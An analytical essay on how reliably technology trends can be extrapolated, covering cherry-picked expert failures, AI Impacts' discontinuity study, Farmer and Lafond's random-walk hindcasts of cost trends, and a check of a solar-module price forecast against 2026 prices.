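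*Dennard Scaling Ended and Everything Changed* concludes that leakage made further free speed gains physically impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor instead describe a business decision, in which manufacturers judged higher clock speeds too costly and mostly pointless. The two accounts are compatible. Intel has since sold chips that briefly reach 6 GHz, so the limit was what buyers would pay for and could keep cool.

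Specialists could foresee that clock speeds would stop rising. In early 2001 the Intel executive Patrick Gelsinger warned chip designers that, on their existing path, processors would within a decade give off as much heat per square centimeter as a nuclear reactor. Intel still pursued higher clock speeds for the next three years.

### The cost of nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, looked forward to electricity "too cheap to meter". Farmer and Lafond found that the cost of nuclear electricity instead rose two- or threefold, and US forecasts stayed too low for several decades. Builders faced tightening safety rules, redesigned plants halfway through construction, and paid interest during the delays.

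Strauss had no American commercial plant to learn from, so his mistake is easy to understand. Later forecasters had less excuse, because they could see what finished plants had cost. Assuming that costs would stay the same would have been more accurate than the official forecasts. Nuclear power is a poor argument against extrapolating trends, because the forecasters went wrong by expecting a break from the trend that never came.

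### The same industries on other measures

People cite these three cases because of how they ended, so nobody can use them to estimate how often fast trends stop. The pool of examples also seems small, since Smil, Raffel, and Narayanan and Kapoor all use aircraft. Each case also depends on choosing one measure of an industry that has several.

In 1976 Richard Ferris, the president of United Airlines, described the air travel of 2026 for the *Chicago Tribune*. Gizmodo's *United's President Predicted in 1976 the Airline Would Fly Supersonic Jets* (2026) checked his predictions. Ferris expected 500-seat supersonic jets on international routes, but no airline flies any. He also expected a ticket from Chicago to San Francisco to cost $820 and one from New York to Honolulu to cost $1,600, far more than the actual prices of about $300 and $600. A few routes don't establish a trend in fares, his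 figures included a guess about inflation, and the deregulation of US airlines in 1978 contributed a lot to the result. Still, a writer who charted fares instead of speed could present air travel as a trend that beat its forecasts.

A writer who wanted examples of decline could find them too. *Slowdown* (Ammous, 2017) notes that commercial flights take longer than they used to. The F-16 is slower than the SR-71, although *Invention & Technology* repeats a claim that six F-16s can do the work of a hundred Second World War bombers.

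Computing is a clearer example. While clock speeds stayed flat, manufacturers kept fitting more transistors onto a chip for the same money and used them to do more work in parallel, so buyers kept getting more computation per dollar. *Efficiency's brief reprieve* (Koomey, 2015) reported that the computation a processor can do per unit of energy at full load had doubled every 2.7 years since 2000, a rate of about thirteenfold over ten years. Graphics chips, which get their speed from parallel work, became the basis of modern AI.

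Some of these other measures also weakened later. *Scaling laws and likely limits to AI* describes cost per transistor as continuing to improve, but Soft Machines reports that the decline in cost began to level off after 2011. Hackaday's *Exponential Growth in Linear Time* (2015) found no performance gain among Intel Core i7 processors of similar power between 2005 and 2015, though the start date can't be right because the first Core i7 came out in 2008. This finding is hard to reconcile with Koomey's figures.

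*Scaling laws and likely limits to AI* draws a hopeful lesson from chips. Buyers wanted transistor density only for the benefits it brought, so when density became hard to increase, manufacturers found other ways to deliver those benefits. AI developers want useful systems, so on this view they will respond to a shortage of training data by looking for another way to build them. The turn to training in reasoning fits that pattern. But nuclear power is a counterexample, because its buyers cared about cost and nobody found another way to make reactors cheap in time.

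### What forecasters had got wrong before the end

Citing a trend that stopped answers the defenders of trend extrapolation only if experts had been predicting its end too early. If the experts had been too optimistic all along, the case is a useful warning about optimistic experts, but it doesn't address the defenders' argument.

Experts were too hopeful about nuclear power and supersonic airliners. Intel's forecast of 10 GHz processors was also too high, and clock speed would count as an answer only if someone could show that a run of earlier forecasts had been too low.

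The airspeed record comes closest. In 1967 F. H. Clauser wrote for a National Academy of Sciences study group, in a passage reprinted as *Conservatives*, that engineers and scientists were invariably too cautious about future trends, including the speed of aircraft. He wrote that when they face difficult immediate problems, they "conjure up visions of a natural barrier ahead" that will flatten the curve. This is nearly Alexander's argument, but Clauser made it two years after the YF-12A set a record that would rise only another 6%.

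Clauser's history was somewhat one-sided. *The Winds of Change in Aeronautics* asserts the opposite, that air transport "has always lagged behind the predictions made for it". The limits proposed in 1923 and 1936 were later exceeded, but by 1961 Douglas was already promising too much. Forecasters seem to have stopped underestimating aircraft speed some years before it stopped rising. The case still shows that a trend can exceed early predictions of its limit and then stop.

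Readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, objected to their 2024 post for much the same reason Clauser gave. One wrote that for ten years most errors about AI had been in the "underestimate progress" direction. That may well be true, but Clauser had a longer record to draw on, several decades of aviation, when he said the same about engineers.

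## The case for replacing chosen examples with the whole record

Clauser's remark that engineers are invariably too cautious and the complaint that most errors about AI have been underestimates were both claims about frequency. Checking such claims requires counting the forecasts that came true as well as the ones that failed. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) wrote that most arguments he had seen about long-range forecasting used selected examples instead. People who think it is feasible list old forecasts that look prescient, and people who doubt it list forecasts that failed badly.

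Some writers would therefore choose cases by a rule that ignores how they ended, and then count the outcomes. They could draw on existing sources such as the Performance Curve Database and several collections of scored forecasts. In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Aird (2020) used a few examples that several writers on AI risk share to explain why hand-picked cases can't substitute for such a count.

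One of those writers is the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, he says that when eminent scientists confidently dismiss a technology, that is a reason to be skeptical of it "but not to bet our lives against it", because their track record is too poor. Another is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. His 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is about whether people will get a clear warning before AI can match human abilities in general. He argues that key technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to leading scientists. Both rely on the examples of Ernest Rutherford, Enrico Fermi and Wilbur Wright. Aird largely agreed with their conclusions but thought these examples supported them less clearly than Ord and Yudkowsky implied.

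### Rutherford, Fermi and Wright

Ord and Russell both tell the story of how Rutherford called atomic energy "moonshine" in 1933 and Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction by the next morning. Ord adds in a footnote that there is some debate about when Szilard had the idea and how much he had worked out, and that he went looking for it partly because Rutherford's confidence had annoyed him. Aird thought this made Rutherford's failure less surprising, since the discovery hadn't been about to happen anyway. A commenter replied that if dismissals provoke the discoveries they rule out, people have even less reason to rely on them, and Aird mostly conceded the point. Ord also raises the possibility that Rutherford foresaw a weapon and was hiding it, in which case his public statement was misleading even though his judgment was sound.

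Fermi told Szilard in 1939 that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and in 1942 he oversaw the first one. Asked what he meant by remote, he said ten percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that ten percent isn't remote if it means that people may die. Yudkowsky presents the same remark as 90% confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Aird pointed out that things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so Fermi may have judged the odds well but described them badly. If a forecaster correctly gives ten unrelated events a 10% chance each, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will happen, and people will retell the forecast that mentioned it. Judging how well Fermi estimated odds would require his other forecasts too.

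Yudkowsky himself had allowed in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (2013) that the ten percent may have been reasonable, because every route to nuclear weapons may have depended on the Earth having enough of one form of uranium. But commenters on Aird's post pointed out that the word "remote" misleads listeners, whatever number the speaker had in mind. This matters for AI as well, because experts who call a danger remote often don't give a number.

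In a 1908 speech in Paris, Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. Aird suggested that Wilbur might have invented or embellished the remark, which makes the achievement sound greater, or might have been venting frustration. Frustration is plausible, because the brothers' 1901 glider had performed even worse than their first. A commenter objected that this was all speculation, and Aird had no evidence against the story. But even if the remark was sincere, Wilbur made it privately to his brother, so it is poor evidence about how far to trust published forecasts.

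Ord also mentions a "staggering list" of eminent scientists who thought flight impossible or decades away. Aird looked up two quotations from a list that Yudkowsky had cited. One seemed genuine, but for the other he found only pages that repeated it without a source.

Yudkowsky adds that most of the world learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Aird answered that the bomb was a secret wartime project, which Harry Truman heard about only on becoming president, whereas AI research in 2020 was fairly open. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI Impacts' study of sudden jumps, replied in a comment that what matters is how open the research will be when the crucial advances come, and that OpenAI had already begun to become less open. Developments since then, such as the heavy redactions in METR's report on Anthropic, support Kokotajlo's view.

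### What these cases say about how often experts are wrong

Aird argued that even if every case were clear-cut, the cases would mainly prove that an expert's dismissal guarantees nothing. Alexander concluded much the same about the Rutherford story. Aird guessed that Ord and Yudkowsky had either looked for failures that suited their point or already knew of some from earlier searches of that kind. Someone searching this way could probably find four such cases whether experts' technology forecasts were right 99% of the time or 1% of the time, whereas four forecasts drawn at random that all proved wrong would have settled which rate was correct.

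Aird also noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell had used the same small set of cases. He thought they had probably influenced one another, but that the overlap might also be weak evidence that clear failures are hard to find. He hadn't searched for more cases himself.

Yudkowsky has a partial defense, because his essay also argues that an expert's statement that a technology is distant carries almost no information about timing. He grants that people also said flight was decades away when it really was, but he argues that experts who can't yet see how to do something will say "fifty years" whether it is fifty years off or two. Testing this would require knowing how often leading researchers called a technology distant shortly before it arrived, and how often they did so long before. A researcher could legitimately estimate the first rate by starting with technologies that did arrive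 and looking up what the leading people had been saying five years earlier. But Yudkowsky's examples are arrivals for which he already knew of an embarrassing quotation, so they can't supply that rate.

Several commenters defended the use of a few cases. One wrote that small samples can be very informative, citing an example from the book *How to Measure Anything* in which someone with no idea how heavy a gram is can learn roughly what jelly babies weigh by weighing one. Aird agreed and edited his post to put less weight on the number of cases. But the jelly baby in the example was picked at random. If someone had searched a thousand packets for the heaviest one, its weight would be a poor guide to the weight of the rest. The example therefore addresses the objection to sample size but not the objection to selection.

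Another commenter thought that Aird had given himself too many ways to discount a failed forecast. A critic can dismiss one as badly worded, insincere, private, self-defeating or made in ignorance of secret work, but the average expert prediction of the twentieth century probably has flaws just as bad. A critic who excuses each failure separately could conclude that experts never fail. This is a good objection to Aird's treatment of the individual cases, but it is irrelevant to how Ord and Yudkowsky chose them.

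Anyone compiling a fuller record has to decide what counts as a forecast and as a failure before looking at the results, and then apply the same standard to the successes. Muehlhauser found that old forecasts often make this difficult. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast must be.

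Kokotajlo's comment is the only reply to Aird's post that answers the selection objection. He wrote that even cherry-picked examples are useful if they come from a small enough set. If history contains only 100 important technological advances, and the airplane and the atomic bomb both took almost the whole world by surprise, then at least 2% of important advances did so. If both would also make a list of the top 20, then at least 10% of those 20 did. How the examples were chosen doesn't affect these minimums, because he fixed the total in advance and any missed cases could only raise the percentage.

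Kokotajlo's argument also changes the reference class from all technologies to the important ones. Aird admitted he hadn't thought about this explicitly, and agreed that Ord and Yudkowsky mostly cared about those. But people judge importance in hindsight. In 1961, when Douglas was forecasting a market for hundreds of Mach 3 airliners, a forecaster could easily have put supersonic travel on a list of important technologies. A list of advances that arrived also leaves out whatever experts dismissed and nobody built. It can give a minimum for how often important arrivals surprise people, but not the share of dismissals that turn out to be wrong.

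A minimum of 2% may still be enough for Ord, since few people would bet humanity's survival against a 2% chance. It is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether AI will keep improving, because the true probability could be anywhere from 2% to 100%.

*Technology Forecasting*, an essay by Gwern, supports Ord's conclusion with a causal argument rather than a count of cases. A technology succeeds if any one approach works, so a pessimist has to be right that every approach will fail. If ten independent approaches each have a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program both pursued several approaches in parallel for this reason. However, approaches often fail together. Supersonic airliners of every design, for example, faced the same rise in fuel prices. Gwern accepts that some technologies have a bottleneck with no way around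 it, but most of the essay's historical examples are technologies that succeeded, so they can't show how common such bottlenecks are.

### AI Impacts' study of sudden jumps

Kokotajlo proposed AI Impacts' study as a rough substitute for a random sample. Its researchers had picked advances because they broke a trend rather than because they embarrassed an expert. He conceded that the two are probably correlated, but thought the sample was surely less biased than the cases that Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell used. Someone could check how many of the advances had surprised people at the time.

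The researchers collected about ninety suggestions, some through a bounty that Discover reported as $50 to $500. They then looked for measures that a suggested advance might have affected. AI Impacts explains that if someone told them fishing hooks had become radically stronger in 1997, they might look for data on the strength of hooks, yearly spending on hooks or the number of fish a hook could catch. Their choice of measures depended heavily on what data they could find. They had not yet examined or finished about fifty of the suggestions.

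A *discontinuity*, in this study, is an advance that arrives years ahead of the earlier trend. For a trend that had been rising by a steady amount each year, its size in years is

(new value − previous value) / (earlier gain per year) − years since the previous value

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it now jumps to 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values. AI Impacts recorded discontinuities of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. A researcher also judged whether each was *robust*, meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend.

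AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) gives results for 38 trends in about 21 areas, while Grace's summary of the project gives 37 trends.

| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | Robust, at least 10 years | Robust, at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 16 (42%) | 12 (32%) |

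These 38 trends amount to fewer than 38 independent pieces of evidence, because one event could cause discontinuities in several trends at once. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic did so in 1919 for both passengers and military loads. Ten events produced all 14 of the large, robust discontinuities. The smaller ones cluster too, with warships and tall structures supplying at least 37 of the 88. The two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and errors in image recognition, had none, though the image recognition result is weak because AI Impacts had only two years of earlier data for comparison.

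Results also depend on the shape a researcher expects a trend to have. AI Impacts normally assumed linear or exponential trends, and found 17 discontinuities in two measures of British warship size. When it instead assumed a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply toward a fixed date, all 17 disappeared. The same change reduced the discontinuity for the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of 1858, from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

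The study treats the technologies in the Ord and Yudkowsky dispute differently. AI Impacts credits nuclear weapons with about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight, though it found no clear progress in cost-effectiveness. It doesn't count the Wright brothers' 1903 flight as a jump in airspeed, because the flight is the first data point in the series and the method requires at least two earlier ones. The method therefore misses some inventions that create an entirely new ability, the kind that most concerns Yudkowsky.

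### How far the search selected its own result

AI Impacts says it deliberately selected on the outcome. It wanted to learn how easy large discontinuities are to find and when they tend to arise, and did not try to measure how common they are. Its researchers favored technologies, and then measures of those technologies, that seemed likely to show a jump. AI Impacts therefore describes its rates as at most a loose upper bound for similar trends. Even that bound is slightly uncertain, because the researchers examined some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

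The search was imperfect, so it also picked up trends without discontinuities, which makes the results more informative than a list of successes alone. Eighteen of the 38 trends had no discontinuity. Penicillin didn't cause a sudden drop in US syphilis deaths, and breech-loading rifles didn't cause a jump in firing rates, since other guns already fired about as fast. Still, the Wikipedia-based estimate of 8% is probably closer to the true share of technologies with a large, robust jump.

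Selection can also distort conclusions that aren't about rates. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) used AI Impacts' cases to describe how big advances usually happen. One pattern he reported is that the first version of a new device is almost always terrible. A reader objected that the cases came largely from a search for discontinuities and left out technologies that had developed more smoothly, such as computers, guns and cell phones. Korzekwa called the objection "basically right", but noted that some of his cases, including penicillin, had turned out not to be discontinuities.

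Another reader went too far in arguing that nobody can avoid cherry-picking, because anyone can choose the technology, the time window and the measure. One person says that the Wright brothers proved the experts wrong, and another asks what happened to flying cars. The reader preferred to reason from physics. Starting from a list that other people compiled for other purposes takes the choice of technologies out of the arguer's hands, and a rule fixed in advance can do the same for dates and measures. The rule may still be bad, but the arguer can't adjust it case by case.

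AI Impacts' study has a more basic limitation for the argument between people who cite solar power and people who cite aircraft, because it doesn't measure whether trends continue or stop. It counts discontinuities, and neither a steady trend nor a plateau produces one. If progress halts for a century and then makes up all the lost ground at once, the study records nothing. Nobody built anything taller than the Egyptian pyramids for nearly four thousand years, and that pause adds nothing to the count. For airspeed, the study lists a single jump, of 19 years in 1956, and its data end with the 1976 record, just as the plateau begins.

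Measuring advances in years of past progress also suits slow trends better than fast ones. If a measure grows by 1% a year, an advance that multiplies it by 2.7 at once equals a century of progress. METR's time horizon was doubling about every seven months when first reported. At that rate, even a ten-year discontinuity would require a jump of about 145,000-fold, from tasks that take a person 50 minutes to tasks that take about sixty years of full-time work. AI Impacts found an average of about one large, robust discontinuity per trend per thousand years, but an AI advance could greatly surprise people and still be far too small to count as one.

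## Whether extrapolating past technology trends errs in one direction

Yearly cost records can show how often technology trends continue, which AI Impacts' list of jumps cannot. The Performance Curve Database, at the Santa Fe Institute, has such records for products from transistors to beer. In a *hindcast*, a researcher sets aside the data after a certain year, extends the earlier trend by a fixed rule, and compares the result with what happened. Expert caution or enthusiasm doesn't affect the forecast, so if the errors are mostly in one direction, the technologies must have tended to improve faster or slower than their earlier trends.

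### Six rules and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind, on 62 technologies, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They used every series they could find that gave both cost and production for at least ten consecutive years and kept the same unit throughout, such as a watt of solar capacity. The longest series covered 39 years.

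The team compared six rules for how a technology's cost falls. Under what they call Moore's law, a generalization of Gordon Moore's forecast about transistors, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units made doubles. People often attribute this to manufacturers getting better with practice. Goddard's rule uses the current year's production instead of the running total, on the theory that savings come from operating at a larger scale. The other three rules were Wright's law with a one-year delay, a combination of Wright and Goddard, and a combination of Wright and Moore.

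The combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it. It explained the same decline in cost in two ways, and adjusting the balance between them made it easy to fit chance variation in the past data. Of the remaining five rules, Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Errors varied about ten times as much from one technology to another as from one rule to another.

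Errors also grew with the *horizon*, the number of years between the forecast and its target date. The team measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. The square root of the typical error rose by about 0.025 for each year of horizon, so the error grew by more with each added year.

This first test can rank the rules but doesn't show which way they err, because the team scored only the size of each error. A technology that ended up costing twice as much as forecast counted the same as one that cost half as much as forecast.

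### Why Moore's law and Wright's law forecast alike

Moore's law depends on the calendar and Wright's law on what manufacturers do, so it is odd that they forecast almost equally well. Sahal had explained why in 1979. Let *p* be the cost of a unit, *x* the total number ever made and *t* the time in years. Wright's law is

*p* = *Bx*<sup>−*w*</sup>

where *B* and *w* are constants for each technology. If total production grows exponentially, *x* = *Ae*<sup>*gt*</sup>, then substituting gives

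*p* = *BA*<sup>−*w*</sup>*e*<sup>−*wgt*</sup>

which is Moore's law, with cost falling at a yearly rate of *wg*.

Solar modules (the panels themselves, without installation) fit this closely. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated that total production doubled about every 2.2 years and that each doubling cut the price by 23%. Together these imply that the price fell about 11% a year, and they got the same rate when they fitted price against time alone.

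Production grows unevenly, but the running total smooths out most of the variation. Growth in Japanese beer production varied around its average by about nine percentage points a year, while growth in the running total varied by less than two. When Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, they gave Wright's law the actual future production figures, and it still beat Moore's law only slightly. In the vast majority of cases the two rules erred in the same direction and by a similar amount, so a finding about the direction of Moore's errors probably holds for Wright's too.

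The rules' forecasts would diverge if production stopped growing. If solar manufacturers froze their yearly output at its current level for ten years, the estimates above imply that the price would fall by about 70% under Moore's law and about 39% under Wright's law. The database can't be used to determine which is right, because it contains few technologies whose production fell much. Lafond and colleagues also warn that although cost and total production clearly move together, nobody has established that one causes the other. For example, lower prices also raise sales.

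### Cost as a random walk

Farmer, who worked on both of these studies, also carried out the test that did examine the direction of error. Farmer and Lafond used only the cost series, and changed how Moore's law treats surprises. Let *y* be the natural logarithm of cost. In their model,

*y*<sub>*t*</sub> = *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *μ* + *n*<sub>*t*</sub>

The *drift*, *μ*, is the average yearly change, so a drift of −0.10 means cost falls by about 10% a year. The *shock*, *n*<sub>*t*</sub>, is the unpredictable part of the year's change. It averages zero, and its standard deviation, *K*, is the technology's *volatility*.

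Nagy and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treated departures from the line as temporary. Their data on solar electricity ended in 2009, after several years of rising costs, so their forecast dropped sharply in its first year to return to the line. In a random walk, by contrast, shocks are permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest cost, however unusual, and adds the drift for each year ahead. The forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes by subtracting the first logarithm from the last and dividing by *m*, so the costs in between don't affect the forecast.

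Such a forecast can miss for two reasons. New shocks will arrive, and over a horizon of *τ* years they contribute *K*²*τ* to the expected squared error. The estimated drift will also be somewhat wrong, because past shocks distorted it. That estimate has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and since the forecaster applies it *τ* times over, it contributes *K*²*τ*²/*m*. The expected squared error is therefore

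*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The table gives the square root of this expression, in multiples of the yearly volatility.

| Horizon (years) | Typical error with 5 yearly changes | Typical error with 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.7 |

When the forecast horizon is longer than the history used to estimate the drift, error in that estimate adds more to the expected squared error than future shocks do. In a 20-year forecast based on five yearly changes, error in the estimated drift accounts for four-fifths of the expected squared error.

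Farmer and Lafond nevertheless used only five year-to-year changes for most of their tests, because short windows allow many more hindcasts from short series. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper over their whole record. They forecast every later year in the data from every possible starting year. This gave 8,212 hindcasts, of which 6,391 had horizons of up to 20 years.

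The errors grew with the forecast horizon, as the formula predicts. The data include several technologies whose trends changed abruptly, and the model makes no special allowance for them. Farmer and Lafond concluded that such breaks happen but are not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless. Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "baseless speculation" is therefore too strong for extrapolating technology costs, because a forecaster can estimate in advance how large the errors will be.

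Forecasts also improved with longer histories, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest window in the main comparison. If drifts had often changed permanently, older data would have made the forecasts worse. This is a reason to be wary of extrapolating only the latest, fastest stretch of a trend, though a forecast based on the long-run trend can still be too low, as Cotra's was.

### Surprises that carry over

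The formula got the growth of the errors right but not their size. Squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's surprise carry over into the next year:

*y*<sub>*t*</sub> − *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> = *μ* + *v*<sub>*t*</sub> + *θv*<sub>*t*−1</sub>

Here *v*<sub>*t*</sub> is this year's new surprise and *θ* is the share of last year's surprise that carries over into this year. With *θ* = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well at almost every horizon.

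A surprise in a technology's cost carries over for only one year, so a positive *θ* is not evidence that technologies which beat their forecasts will keep beating them after that. If a surprise makes the logarithm of the cost fall by 0.10 more than its drift in one year, the model predicts an extra fall of 0.063 the next year and only the usual drift after that. The logarithm of the cost is then predicted to stay 0.163 below the original forecast. Unexpectedly expensive years carry over in the same way, so a positive *θ* makes forecast errors larger in both directions without making either direction more likely.

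Carryover may partly come from how people record costs. Many of the yearly figures are averages, so a price change in the autumn affects that year's figure a little and the next year's a lot. The value of 0.63 probably reflects other problems as well. When Farmer and Lafond estimated *θ* separately for each technology, the average was only about 0.25, too low to explain the errors. They chose 0.63 because it matched the errors, and they thought the true value probably differs between technologies. Some technologies may also have had lasting changes in drift that the model counts as carryover. If most of those changes had been accelerations, however, costs would have tended to be lower than forecast.

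### Which way the errors lean

Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, even at the lenient 10% significance level. At longer horizons, costs tended to be higher than forecast, so progress was slightly slower than extrapolated.

Actual costs in the database did not tend to fall below the forecasts in the first decade, and after that they showed a slight tendency to exceed them. If technologies in general improved faster than simple extrapolation predicts, most costs would have fallen below the forecasts, by a margin that grew with the horizon. The database also gives little support to the opposite view, that improving technologies usually level off soon after someone extrapolates their trend, because that would have pushed costs above the forecasts well before year 12.

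The forecasts are for the median cost, so if they are unbiased, about half of all trends should beat them. Selective citing alone can turn that even split into a long list made up almost entirely of trends that beat their forecasts, so such a list is compatible with unbiased forecasts.

The result weakens Scott Alexander's argument less than it may seem to. His cases are trends that exceeded forecasts of a flattening, and a trend can do that merely by continuing. Solar installations could have exceeded the International Energy Agency's forecasts every year without once exceeding an extrapolation of their past growth. The hindcasts support continuing the trend as a default forecast for the next decade, which is close to what Alexander recommends. They don't support forecasting above the trend on the grounds that trends usually turn out higher than expected.

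A test that finds no significant bias doesn't show that the bias is zero. The 6,391 hindcasts amount to far fewer independent tests, because two ten-year hindcasts that start a year apart for the same technology share nine of their ten target years. Long series also supply a disproportionate number of the hindcasts. US milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270 of them, going by the series lengths that Farmer and Lafond list. They report that weighting every technology equally makes no qualitative difference.

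The evidence on long horizons is especially thin. Only 20 of the 53 technologies have enough data for a 12-year hindcast, and only nine have enough for a 20-year one. Of the 121 hindcasts at 20 years, 54 are for milk. The slight slowdown could be a real tendency of technologies or reflect the history of the few products with long records. On the other hand, Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies with hindsight, selecting those that had improved over their whole record, which if anything would hide slowdowns.

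Later tests haven't added much independent evidence on bias. Lafond and colleagues found that the errors of Wright's law were compatible with a model whose errors center on zero, but they used mostly the same series. Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, collects a decade of such models from one research institute in Oxford. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, study how widely technologies spread rather than how cheap they get.

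### Long runs of luck

A technology can beat its forecast for many years even when the forecasting rule has no bias. Suppose a forecaster knows a technology's drift exactly, the shocks are independent, and the forecaster makes one ten-year forecast and never updates it. Because shocks are permanent, a technology whose cost starts below the forecast tends to stay below it. The chance that the cost is below the forecast in all ten years is about 18%, and the chance that it is above in all ten is the same. Out of 53 such technologies, about nine would beat their forecasts every year and another nine would fall short every year. Such runs would be more common if the drift were estimated from five yearly changes.

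A writer who came across only the nine trends that continued could easily conclude that forecasters keep underestimating technological progress, but could find equally convincing evidence that they overestimate it in the nine trends that faltered.

Luck is a much poorer explanation for repeated misses in one direction when forecasters start again from the latest figures every year. Each one-year forecast then already accounts for earlier shocks, so it has an even chance of being too high or too low. Ten misses in a row in a direction chosen in advance would happen about once in a thousand tries. Carryover between years makes such a run more likely, but the probability is still below 1%. The repeated misses that Alexander shows came from institutions that kept updating their forecasts, so they are better evidence of a fault in the institutions' methods than of an upward tendency in technology.

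### Faster trends are harder to forecast

Technologies that improve faster also tend to be more volatile. Farmer and Lafond's best straight line through the 53 technologies is

*K* = 0.02 − 0.76*μ*

and it accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. They knew of no reason to expect this in advance. They suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

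| Technology | Drift | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 |
| Hard disk drives | −0.58 | 0.32 |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 |

For a technology that lies exactly on the line with a drift of −0.05, a ten-year forecast based on ten yearly changes has a typical error of a factor of 1.3 in either direction, ignoring carryover. For one with a drift of −0.50, the typical error rises to a factor of 6. Someone who extrapolates a fast trend ten years ahead should therefore expect to be badly wrong, even if the method has no bias.

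Continued improvement is easier to predict for the fast technology than for the slow one. The fast technology's cost is forecast to fall by a factor of about 150, so even if the actual cost is six times as high as forecast, it will still have fallen about 25-fold. The slow technology's cost is forecast to fall by a factor of only 1.6, and a fairly ordinary run of bad luck could cancel that.

The straight line depends heavily on a few technologies. Five of the 53 (transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing) have drifts of −0.36 or faster, and none of the others is faster than −0.12. The relation still held when Farmer and Lafond fitted it on logarithmic scales, where these five stand out less, but it accounted for 73% of the variation.

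The shortage of fast technologies also limits the finding of no bias. The five fast technologies supply 1,041 of the 6,391 hindcasts, about a sixth, and Farmer and Lafond don't separately report the direction of errors for these five. The finding therefore applies mostly to technologies that get cheaper by a few percent a year, such as milk, aluminum and industrial chemicals. Hindcasts for the fast group could still be biased in either direction.

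### The solar forecast, thirteen years on

Farmer and Lafond also used their model to forecast the price of solar modules beyond 2013, when it was $0.82 per watt of capacity. They estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes, and took *θ* = 0.63 from the full set of technologies.

For 2030, 17 years ahead, the expected change in the logarithm of the price is 17 × −0.10 = −1.7. This puts the median forecast at $0.15 in 2013 dollars. With carryover, the variance of the error is

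*K*²/(1 + *θ*²) × [−2*θ* + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*²)(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)]

With these numbers, the error has a variance of about 1.07 and a standard deviation of 1.03. The 2030 price would be at least as high as in 2013 only if the error were at least +1.7, or 1.65 standard deviations, which has about a 5% chance of happening. Without carryover, the standard deviation would be 0.76 and the chance about 1.3%.

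The forecast is that solar modules will probably get cheaper, but two standard deviations on either side of the median span about $0.02 to $1.18, so they could become almost free or rise in price.

For 2026 the same method gives a median of about $0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.86. The cheapest type of module sold in Europe for $0.132 in October 2026 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *European solar module and inverter prices rose in October*). In September, modules were priced at $0.11 in China and $0.30 in the US (Fazal, 2026, *Solar Panel Prices 2026*), and by December the US price had passed $0.40 (*US module prices reach over $0.40/W after Section 232 rules*, 2026). The table converts these prices to 2013 dollars, assuming that US prices in general have risen by about 40% since then.

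| Market | Price per watt | In 2013 dollars | Distance from the median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, September 2026 | $0.11 | $0.08 | 1.2 standard deviations below |
| Europe, October 2026 | $0.132 | $0.09 | 1.0 below |
| US, September 2026 | $0.30 | $0.21 | almost exactly on it |
| US, December 2026 | over $0.40 | over $0.29 | at least 0.3 above |

European prices are probably the fairest comparison. Farmer and Lafond used consulting firms' figures for average selling prices, and Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) continues that series from 2010 with European benchmark prices. US prices also reflect trade rules, which have little to do with solar manufacturing technology.

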